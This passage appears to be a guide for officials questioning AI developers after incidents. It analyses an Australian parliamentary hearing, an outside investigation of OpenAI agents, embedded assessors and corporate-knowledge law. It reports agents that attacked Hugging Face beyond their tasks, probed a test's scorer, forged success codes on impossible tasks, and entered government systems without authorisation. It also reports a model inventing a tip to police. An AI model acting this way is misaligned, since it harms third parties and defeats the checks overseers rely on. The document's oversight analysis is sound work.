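The committee called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Called To Appear At Australian AI Probe* (2026). An Australian committee has little practical power to compel someone who lives in California. Altman declined, and OpenAI sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Anthropic sent Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, and Jeffrey Bleich, its international special envoy. Bleich is a former US ambassador to Australia and was Cruise's chief legal officer at the time of the San Francisco collision.

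The committee had to divide its attention between the breach and other matters. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the morning session was largely about whether AI companies should pay to train models on Australian songs, books and journalism, and Google and Microsoft were due to give evidence the same afternoon as OpenAI and Anthropic.

A witness at a hearing can answer from personal knowledge, from a position the company prepared or from the results of a search, or can defer the answer. Each type of response needs a different follow-up question. The table sorts the main answers that journalists quoted. The classifications are inferences, since the witnesses did not label their answers.

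| Answer | What it probably rested on | Useful follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Kwon: OpenAI's models accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to" | Prepared position | "Were they authorised to?" |
| Kwon: the company waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts | Prepared position | "Who decided to wait, and which facts were missing?" |
| Kwon: OpenAI had found no Australian incidents beyond those already public | Result of an unfinished search, with the remainder deferred | "Which incidents do you count as public, and how much have you left to search?" |
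| Kwon: Australia might not have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email | Opinion | Ask Services Australia what its own monitoring recorded |
| Kwon: alignment work now takes a "low double-digit percentage" of OpenAI's computing power | Prepared position | "What is the figure, and what does it include?" |
| Orr: Anthropic had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems, "and we have looked" | Result of a search | "What did you search, and how much would that search miss?" |
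| Orr: he could not say what Anthropic's customers had done | A limit on the search | "Which customers' records do you keep?" |
| Orr: Anthropic would report a breach "within a matter of days or sooner" | Prepared position or promise | "Days from what?" |

None of these answers clearly rests on something the witness saw or did. Kwon may have taken part in the decision to wait, and if so he could have described it from memory, but he spoke of what "we" wanted. Executives naturally speak this way, but it leaves the committee without the name of anyone who made the decision.

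### Small differences in wording

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published eight days before the hearing, OpenAI apologised and said its models had acted "in ways they were not authorised to". Kwon's apology at the hearing was almost the same, but used "directed" instead of "authorised". This may only be a speechwriter's preference. But Albanese had said that an official inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, and a lack of authorisation is usually central to a computer-crime case. A committee member with both texts could have asked Kwon whether he still accepted the earlier one.

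Kwon's answer about further incidents depended on which ones were already known, and nobody seems to have listed those at the hearing. Information Age counted at least five Australian government websites at the time, and Bot Mutiny had already reported a notice from OpenAI about a sixth. If Kwon and the committee had different numbers in mind, they could have understood his answer differently. No later Australian case appears to have become public, so his answer has not been overturned. But OpenAI's work was still in progress when he gave it, and he added that the company would adjust its approach if it found more incidents.

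Orr's answer covered less than it seemed to. Anthropic had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts of its own models, but under its "zero data retention" policy it does not keep certain customers' exchanges with Claude, so a later written answer could not have covered those exchanges either. The committee could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had found no sign of its own tests or staff use causing such a breach, but not that Claude had never caused one while a customer was using it.

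Orr's promise to report breaches within days was harder to assess, and Pearlman took it as an apparent dig at OpenAI. Three days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide during a test. According to Bot Mutiny, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic may still have kept to Orr's timetable if most of that delay came before anyone noticed the incident. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery does not help victims of incidents the company has yet to find in its logs.

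### Questions on notice

In Australian parliaments, a witness who cannot answer a question at a hearing can take it "on notice", which means agreeing to answer in writing later. The committee usually sets a deadline and publishes the reply. No answers on notice from OpenAI or Anthropic about the breach appear to be public.

Taking questions on notice suits companies whose knowledge is spread across teams. Kwon could not be expected to remember exactly what share of its computing power OpenAI devotes to alignment, or when each team first saw the Medicare incident, but he could find out in two weeks. Witnesses who can answer later also have less reason to guess.

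Deferring an answer also has drawbacks. Lawyers can draft the reply, the committee cannot interrupt it, and it may arrive after people have stopped paying attention. A witness can also defer to avoid an awkward question he could have answered on the spot. The chair can limit this by asking, before moving on, what the witness knows now and whom he will have to consult for the rest.

Witnesses can also correct what they have said. The Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents* page for another inquiry lists a clarification that a witness sent 17 days after giving evidence in September 2025. An AI developer that is still reviewing its logs when the hearing ends could do the same.

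### Whether OpenAI should have waited

OpenAI said it had meant to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. There were reasons to wait. A review of billions of runs will produce false alarms, and an agency that receives several may ignore later warnings. Officials repeat what a company first tells them, so an early mistake can end up in a minister's speech. By October OpenAI had more than 100 organisations to notify, and each needed an account that its own staff could use.

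The Medicare case gives little reason to wait, though. After 29 days the email was still wrong, or at least seriously misleading, about credentials, and in the meantime anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it. Services Australia confirmed the flaw, the fact that mattered most for its own security, within four days of reading the email. It also had records that OpenAI lacked, much as Hugging Face had in July, and old server logs may be gone by the time a company has perfected its report.

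Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information". The company had accepted in its September statement that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Early notice seems right for the organisation whose system an agent has entered. The case for telling the public immediately is weaker, because an announcement can draw attackers to a flaw that nobody has fixed. The government had closed the portal and moved its data by the time Albanese spoke.

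Partial notice can still mislead if it includes reassurance. In mid-August OpenAI could presumably have written that its model had run commands on the server in June, and that the company did not yet know everything the model had taken. That would have been accurate then and would still be accurate now. "No evidence" of access to credentials was a conclusion, and the company needed to explain what it had checked before offering it. A first notice should give the date, the system and the method, name a contact who can be reached by phone, and leave reassurance for later. If a later finding contradicts the notice, the company should tell the agency.

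OpenAI told Victoria's health department on 10 September, the same day as Services Australia, but it did not tell the New South Wales crime statistics bureau until 18 September or the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare until 24 September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. The institute was the agent's first target that morning. Telling it last makes some sense, since the material that agents downloaded from it appears to have been public, but OpenAI could have sent a one-line warning in August with little effort.

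### What a prepared witness could have added

The committee got a lot from Kwon. He apologised in public, conceded that the response "was not good enough", promised to notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, and said OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting of such incidents. A security engineer could not have committed the company to any of this, and later inquiries can hold OpenAI to it.

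He added less about what had happened inside the company. The tabled emails, released 48 days after the hearing, gave a firmer date for OpenAI's discovery than the "mid-August" in its apology. They came from the government's files, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. OpenAI could have supplied the date itself if someone had asked for it in advance and the company had sent a witness prepared to speak for all its teams.

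The committee had called the chief executives by 27 September, which left at least nine days. With the invitation it could have sent a short list of topics:

1. When each team at OpenAI first learned of the Medicare incident, and when Altman did.
2. Who decided to wait, who disagreed, and what the company learned between the internal record and the email.
3. Who wrote the email, what they had checked before ruling out access to credentials, and when OpenAI discovered the error.
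4. Why the company used a public inbox, and whether anyone there suggested telephoning the Australian Signals Directorate.
5. How OpenAI searched for other Australian incidents, including at state agencies and organisations outside government.

A witness would have needed a few days to prepare for these topics by interviewing the security team, the email's author and whoever briefed Altman. The third topic was ready to use because both the email and OpenAI's contradictory statement had become public a week before the hearing.

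A prepared witness might still have refused to answer some questions. Because a criminal case was possible, OpenAI's lawyers would probably have resisted naming the people who decided to wait, and the committee would have had to choose between pressing for names and accepting job titles. Even from titles, the committee would have learned whether the decision came from security staff who were still checking the facts or from lawyers and executives who already had them.

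## Check the company's account against other sources

The Australian government's emails about the Medicare breach came out too late for the committee to ask OpenAI's witness about them. An inquiry that looks for such sources early can use them while the company is still answering questions.

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Outside investigators, whom a company admits after an incident | What happened, according to the records they receive | Anything beyond the agreed questions and dates |
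| Embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's | How the company tests and monitors its models from month to month | Evidence that the company redacts, and the work of teams they never meet |
| Current and former employees | Who knew what, and which warnings managers rejected | Projects they had no access to, and events after they left |
| Affected third parties, such as Hugging Face | What reached their systems, and when | Why a model did it, and intrusions they never noticed |
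| Original records, such as logs, tickets and chats | What people and machines recorded at the time | Events that nobody recorded, and entries that somebody deleted or altered |

### What outside investigators added at OpenAI

The main test so far of an outside check on an AI developer is METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to help read the records.

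OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. They also spoke at some length to nine OpenAI researchers. They counted about 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on the unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

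The investigation changed the explanation of the attack. In July OpenAI had reported that its agents broke in to steal the answers to a hacking test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into by the required method. Agents with impossible tasks had already worked out how to generate the codes that prove success, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, a check OpenAI had never switched on.

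This difference affects the remedy. A company that thinks its agents were trying to get the answers might simply hide the answers better. The later explanation suggests it should also remove the impossible tasks and ask why its agents were so willing to cheat.

Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, so the attack also can't be blamed on a few rogue agents. The written reasoning of those that joined shows they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

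### How far OpenAI let them look

For the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. A search like that tends to find agents whose role is already understood. After the investigators raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them repeats. It chose these by a simpler rule, taking any agent that used the main board.

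The investigators then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An inquiry can use the same check whenever it has two records of the same events, because an entry found in only one suggests that something is missing from the other.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions and what the agents did, thought and concealed. They left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the safeguards worked and how well OpenAI had handled the incident. The investigators therefore could not establish who at OpenAI had seen the earlier message board in May, or why staff let the tests continue on 27 June.

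The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and 13 July because the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. Critics said the period was too short. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and Wijk and colleagues noted that the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July.

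OpenAI's dates are reasonable for a study of one attack, but they are a poor basis for judging whether the company had control of its agents. A reader who hears of an "independent investigation" may assume it covered that question too.

The investigators also could not run the research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would do the same thing again, or something worse. Shortly before the investigation, METR had proposed that outside researchers be able to run every model involved in an incident and search its training data. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

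OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. Citing intellectual property, it allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they marked. They stood by their findings, but said that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. An official with a subpoena would not have had to consider that.

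Anyone relying on the report should look for the words "OpenAI stated", which introduce claims such as the company's reasons for the dates and its statement that it never intended the model for production. These are still the company's own claims, even though they appear in someone else's report.

### Assessors who stay

Investigators who arrive after an incident have to reconstruct what an assessor already inside the company might have seen. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

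In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would give outside evaluators continuing "employee-like access". Sam Altman then promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements.

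| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, continuing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
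| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools | Training, evaluations and internal use, under agreed rules | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact in narrow categories | Apollo publishes and can explain the limits on its work | Transluce publishes; OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

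*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can redact certain categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

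OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also said it expects to deepen the relationships.

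These limits matter a lot when knowledge is divided between teams. An assessor often discovers an overlooked team when somebody mentions it in passing, which is less likely to happen if the company has approved everyone in the conversation.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. If the pilot's publication rule had applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, Transluce could have published nothing about the model behind 95% of the agents. Transluce will, however, report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and the choice of partners but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise. That seems right for now, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027.

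### Can an official question the assessor?

METR's first large study under the new kind of access examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the study from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate.

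Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. It also states that Anthropic could redact *any* non-public information, which covers much more than the categories announced in October. The study began in August, so earlier terms may have applied. An official who relies on an assessor's report should ask which terms applied to it.

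On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the UK House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full version. The company refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted on the company's behalf that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked that day for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne has the better argument, because Anthropic objected that competitors would benefit, and competitors would not see a copy that the committee kept secret.

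The committee could also invite METR to give evidence. METR's staff might be unable to describe the redacted material, but they could explain how they reached their conclusions and how much depended on evidence the public cannot see. The FTC, whose investigation already includes METR, can demand the redacted material, since a private confidentiality agreement does not usually excuse anyone from complying with a legal demand. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so an official could ask that committee for them. Transluce's published terms do not provide for giving them to a regulator.

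### Are assessors independent enough?

METR has criticised Anthropic while depending on it for access. In May, METR (2026) argued that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey.

METR's access has also exposed a difference between two versions of the same document. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic said it was plausible that the true figure was higher than that, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Someone who read only the public version would have thought Anthropic more certain than it was, though neither statement was necessarily false.

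Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to staff at AI companies. METR's record so far is evidence that it is willing to criticise, but nobody yet knows what would happen after a finding that threatened Anthropic's business.

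Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of US bank regulators, who station examiners inside the largest banks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise bases inspectors at nuclear power plants. The important difference is that these examiners and inspectors work for the government. A bank cannot end its examiners' access or edit their findings, and the regulators can order changes.

Supervision of this kind seems to help. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2020 that banks receiving more attention from supervisors held less risky loans, without growing more slowly. But even inspectors with legal powers miss things. Dozens of federal examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when its traders in London lost more than $6 billion, and a Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld important information about the trades from the examiners. The nuclear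 regulator had inspectors on site at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid by the time workers found the hole in 2002. Congress's audit office later concluded that the regulator's oversight had not produced accurate information about the plant's condition.

Six assessors at an AI developer will probably miss things too, especially if they see mainly what the company shows them. They should be able to choose some records and interviewees at random.

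### What employees can safely report

Employees can tell an inquiry about warnings that managers ignored, which may not appear in any report. The law protects some of these disclosures.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, which broadly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

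An engineer who saw the invented agent log in to a university's server might not qualify, because one login is unlikely to be catastrophic. California's older whistleblower law covers employees in general, including when they testify to an official inquiry, but they must reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of the law. It may be unclear whether anyone broke the law when a model acted on its own, so the engineer should talk to a lawyer first.

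Confidentiality agreements discourage people from speaking even where a court would not enforce them. US trade secret law protects someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. That protection does not cover an employee who sends the same information to a journalist. Fear of dismissal may matter more than the law, particularly at OpenAI after it dismissed members of its safety team in the autumn.

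Compartmentalization also limits what a willing employee can report about projects they don't work on. An investigator should ask what the employee saw personally, what they heard from colleagues and who would know the rest. The employee may be mistaken or have a grievance, so it helps to get a date or ticket number that leads to a document for checking their account. The inquiry should then request a whole month's tickets from the company, because asking for that one ticket could identify the source.

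### One fact, two routes

An inquiry can't check everything twice, so it should choose the facts its conclusions depend on, such as the date of discovery or the number of systems a model entered, and look for two independent sources for each.

OpenAI's transcripts indicate that the agents attacking Hugging Face lost access on 13 July, and Hugging Face reports that it cut them off that day. Hugging Face's evidence did not pass through OpenAI, so it independently supports that date. The outside investigators had only OpenAI's account to support the claim that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June. An inquiry should record this as the company's claim until it has seen the logs.

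Separate reports can depend on the same evidence. OpenAI's August report and the outside investigation relied on many of the same internal records, and OpenAI drew on the investigation when it wrote its report. If OpenAI's logs omitted something, both could miss it. Several news stories that quote the same employee also count as one source. The investigator has to trace each account back to the person who saw the event or the machine that recorded it.

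When two routes disagree, the inquiry should put the difference to the company in writing. Suppose the developer in the invented case reports a single login to the university, but the university's own server log shows three. The letter might read:

> You told the committee that your agent logged in to the university's server once, on 2 March. The university's attached log shows logins from the same address on 2, 5 and 9 March. Which account is correct? Within ten days, please send the records you relied on, name the people who checked them and explain the difference.

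A discrepancy may have an innocent explanation. Time zones can shift a date by a day, as they did for the Medicare breach. The developer might have counted the three logins as one incident, or another company's agent might have used the same exposed password. If the source is an employee, the inquiry should get a document that supports the claim before it writes to the developer, and leave out any detail that only a few people could have known.

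## Hold the company liable for what its parts knew

An inquiry can prove that a company's answer was false and that somebody there knew the truth, without finding anyone who lied. Whether the company is liable then depends on the legal test for what a company knows.

### When an employee's knowledge counts as the company's

Courts attribute to a company what its employees do and know in their jobs. Under the basic rule in US criminal law, *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), a company is guilty if an employee commits an offence within the scope of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court applied the rule to crime in 1909, in a case about a railway that paid illegal rebates.

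The second condition excludes some serious wrongdoing. The Seventh Circuit's *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc* (2008) gives the example of an employee who embezzles tens of millions of dollars and hides the theft, causing the company to overstate its assets to investors. The company has not committed fraud, because the thief was not acting on its behalf.

Under this rule, a prosecutor must show that at least one employee had the state of mind the offence requires. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) describes a case in which no employee did. Employee A certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Employee B knows of a conflict but has never heard of the certificate. The company has made a false statement, but neither employee lied. Some courts have tried to close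 this gap with the collective knowledge doctrine, which attributes to a company the combined knowledge of its employees.

### The withdrawals at the Bank of New England

The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000 to the government within 15 days. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough, a regular customer, handed a teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received a single bundle of cash totalling more than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

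The bank was guilty only if it had acted wilfully, meaning that it knew about the reporting duty and intended to disobey it. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew of the duty if any one employee did. She added that the jury could combine what different employees knew. If employee A knew one part of the duty, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all."

In a separate instruction on intent, she told the jury that the bank acted wilfully if an employee wilfully failed to file a report, or if the failure resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". She told them to judge indifference by looking at how the bank taught its staff the law, whether it checked that they complied and how it responded to warnings.

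The jury convicted the bank on all 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers. On appeal, the bank argued that the instruction on knowledge let a jury convict it merely for having a poor communications network. The appeals court replied that companies divide knowledge into small parts, and that a company knows the sum of those parts. Because the bank was compartmentalized like any large company, the judges thought the instruction "not only proper but necessary".

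However, a former teller testified that Patricia Murphy, a head teller, knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report McDonough because he was "a good customer". Other employees suspected that he was a bookmaker. Nyquist and colleagues conclude that the conviction seems to have rested on Murphy's intent, which would make it an ordinary case of one guilty employee rather than one based on the combined knowledge of innocent employees.

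That is plausible but not certain. The jury acquitted Murphy of helping the bank break the law, and the appeals court also held that the staff's failure to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable could count as flagrant indifference. So the case is good authority for combining what different employees knew, but weaker authority for convicting a company in which nobody meant any harm.

### PG&E after the San Bruno explosion

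On 9 September 2010 a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and injuring 58. Prosecutors charged the company, but no individuals, with knowingly and wilfully breaking pipeline safety rules. They told the grand jury that it could consider the actions of all of PG&E's employees together.

PG&E objected that no court had ever combined the intent of different employees in this way, but Judge Thelton Henderson refused to dismiss the charges. According to *Prosecuting the Corporate Mind* (Crudo and Schalkwyk, 2017), he reasoned that PG&E had a legal duty to follow the rules, and that if its employees' knowledge showed it had failed to do so, the company could "be said to have 'willfully' disregarded" that duty.

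A jury convicted PG&E in August 2016 on five of 11 safety counts. Lawyers disagree about whether the verdict rested on collective intent. Solow, a former head of the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, wrote soon afterwards in *What Does A Corporation Have to “Know” To Be Criminally Prosecuted?* that it was the first time in decades that a company had been convicted of a wilful crime on that theory. Nyquist and colleagues say that Henderson's final instruction allowed the jury to find that PG&E acted wilfully only if a particular employee had. Their account is probably more accurate, because they cite the instruction, whereas Solow's description sounds more like Henderson's earlier ruling. The case therefore shows that a prosecution based on collective intent can reach trial, but not that it can win a conviction.

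The same jury also convicted PG&E of obstruction, which is more relevant to an official inquiry. During the accident investigation, the company gave the National Transportation Safety Board a policy under which it had not treated many of its oldest pipelines as high-risk. It later sent a letter trying to withdraw the document, claiming that it had sent an unapproved draft by mistake. But PG&E had been following the policy since 2009, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*PG&E Found Guilty Of Obstruction Of An Agency Proceeding And Multiple Violations*). The jury found that the company had intentionally and corruptly tried to influence or impede the investigation.

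### Courts that refuse to add knowledge together

Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactively contaminated materials, and certified that it had no conflicts of interest. It also had business relationships with companies involved in such recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, a civil law against cheating the government out of money. The trial judge told jurors to treat all the employees' knowledge as "one collective pool of information", and the court ordered SAIC to pay about $6.5 million in damages and penalties.

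The D.C. Circuit (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, threw out the fraud verdict. It objected that the jury instruction could turn a failure of communication into fraud, because jurors could find that SAIC had acted knowingly even if no employee knew about both sides of its business and the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts.

However, the court did not let companies use their organisational structure as an excuse for not knowing. The False Claims Act defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. If a contractor's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false, the government may be able to use that structure as evidence of deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. An AI developer that sells to the US government and forbids its security staff to tell the contracts team about incidents could face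 this argument.

Massachusetts judges went further in a case about a death in a nursing home. A doctor had ordered that a resident with dementia wear a bracelet that locked the front doors when she came near. An employee asked to tidy the treatment records misunderstood and deleted the order. In April 2004 a substitute nurse found no order in the record and did not check for the bracelet. The resident left in her wheelchair, fell down the steps and died. Like the paralegal who told Cruise's regulator that there were no updates, the nurse relied on a record that other people at the organisation could have corrected.

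In *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America, Inc.* (2010), prosecutors wanted to combine several employees' knowledge and mistakes to convict a nursing home's owner of involuntary manslaughter, which requires at least recklessness. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts rejected this as illogical because several people's negligence does not add up to recklessness, and held that at least one employee had to have been reckless.

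The court was more open to combining facts known to different employees, which Massachusetts already allowed in civil cases. Nyquist and colleagues report that the state's lower appeals court has since accepted this in criminal cases too, if the offence requires only knowledge. In 2022 it relied on employees' combined knowledge to find probable cause for a labour trafficking charge.

### Whose knowledge counts when a company misleads investors

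Investors often sue companies over false public statements, so securities cases have dealt with divided knowledge more often than criminal cases. To get past the first stage, investors must allege facts that strongly suggest the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about it. This rule governs what a complaint must contain and does not bind a criminal court.

In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), the Fifth Circuit considered only the state of mind of the people who made, approved or supplied information for the statement, not what other employees knew.

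The Seventh Circuit explained in *Tellabs* why this can be fair. If a clerk accidentally overstates the company's earnings and the chief executive repeats the figure in good faith, the announcement is false but nobody intended to deceive. But if General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none, the court reasoned, the announcement must have gone through somebody senior enough to know it was false, so investors would not have to name that person.

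They thought Tellabs's case was closer to the second example. The company, which made equipment for fibre-optic networks, told investors that its main product was "still going strong" while demand was collapsing. It was very hard to believe that none of the senior managers behind the statements knew this.

The Second Circuit took a similar view in *Dynex* (2008), a case about bonds backed by loans on manufactured homes. It accepted that investors could show a company's guilty state of mind without identifying a guilty individual, but ruled that these investors had not. The law firm Miller Canfield calls this a "middle position", which investors can rely on when a statement is so important or so dramatically false that some officials must have known it was false.

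The Sixth Circuit once held that an officer's knowledge could count against the company even if the officer had nothing to do with the statement. In *Omnicare* it adopted a narrower rule, which Simpson Thacher's *Sixth Circuit Adopts a “Middle Ground” Formulation for Determining When the Knowledge* (2014) describes as a middle ground of its own. Investors now have to show a reasonably close connection between the knowledge and the false statement, according to Burr & Forman's *Sixth Circuit Narrows Collective-Knowledge For PSLRA Scienter* (2014). The court was willing to consider what was known by the people who prepared or approved a statement and by senior managers who tolerated it afterwards.

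If an AI developer's own agents shut down half its servers in an attack, and a week later the developer denied having had any security incident, it would resemble General Motors in the example. A developer that overlooked one login among millions of test runs would be more like the company with the careless clerk.

### Why intent is harder to add up than facts

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two kinds of addition. Suppose an analyst knows that an agent broke into a university's server on 2 March, and a policy director knows that the company has told Congress there was no break-in. Between them, they have the facts that show the answer was false. It seems reasonable to treat the company as knowing both facts, since it employs both people and could have put them in touch.

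The analyst's and the director's intentions do not combine the way their knowledge does. The analyst intended to file an accurate report and the director intended to answer honestly, and together these do not make an intention to deceive. Crudo and Schalkwyk call knowledge a matter of quantity and intent a matter of quality.

Some scholars think the law should look for intent in the company as a whole. Mihailis Diamantis argued in "Corporate Criminal Minds" (2016) that people already attribute states of mind to groups in everyday life, and that jurors should be free to do the same with companies. Pamela Bucy proposed in 1991 that a company should be guilty when its "ethos" encouraged the crime. These theories fit the fact that a company's rules and habits can outlast everyone who started them. But a jury angry about a disaster may too easily see a guilty mind in a badly run organisation.

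Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein's 1997 article "The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge" attacked even adding together what different employees knew. Solow argues that prosecutors do not need to do this, because they can charge a company whose employee deliberately kept people ignorant. He also cites *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the newspaper had published an advertisement with errors it could have corrected by checking its own files. The Supreme Court held that the stories in the files did not prove the newspaper knew the advertisement was false, because the people responsible for publishing it had to know.

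*Sullivan* is a free-speech case with an unusually demanding standard, so it doesn't settle how to treat a company that misinforms a regulator. But AI developers have the same problem with files on a huge scale. The collective knowledge doctrine adds up what employees know, so it doesn't cover an incident recorded only in a log that no employee has read. Diamantis has suggested in later work that a company's algorithms could count as part of its mind. No court appears to have accepted this, but if one did, an agent's record of a break-in might become the company's knowledge as soon as the agent wrote it.

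### Which false answers are federal crimes

US prosecutors would mainly consider two offences under Title 18. Section 1001, the false-statement law, requires a knowing and wilful falsehood that is material, meaning capable of influencing an official decision. Section 1505 makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct, or try to obstruct, a pending agency proceeding or congressional inquiry. "Corruptly" means with an improper purpose, and the definition expressly includes making a misleading statement and withholding information.

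The two laws apply to slightly different dealings with Congress. Section 1001 covers officially authorised investigations and documents that the law requires a company to submit to Congress. Section 1505 covers inquiries by either chamber or a committee, and these don't always need a formal vote to open them. In *United States v. Mitchell* (1989), the Fourth Circuit upheld convictions for obstructing a less formal committee investigation.

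Replies to the House members' letters of August 2026 therefore probably fall outside both laws, but replies to Senator Hawley's subcommittee investigation are more likely to be covered. A false answer to the FTC could fall under either law, just as PG&E's letter to accident investigators led to a conviction under section 1505.

### A denial that the security team could have corrected

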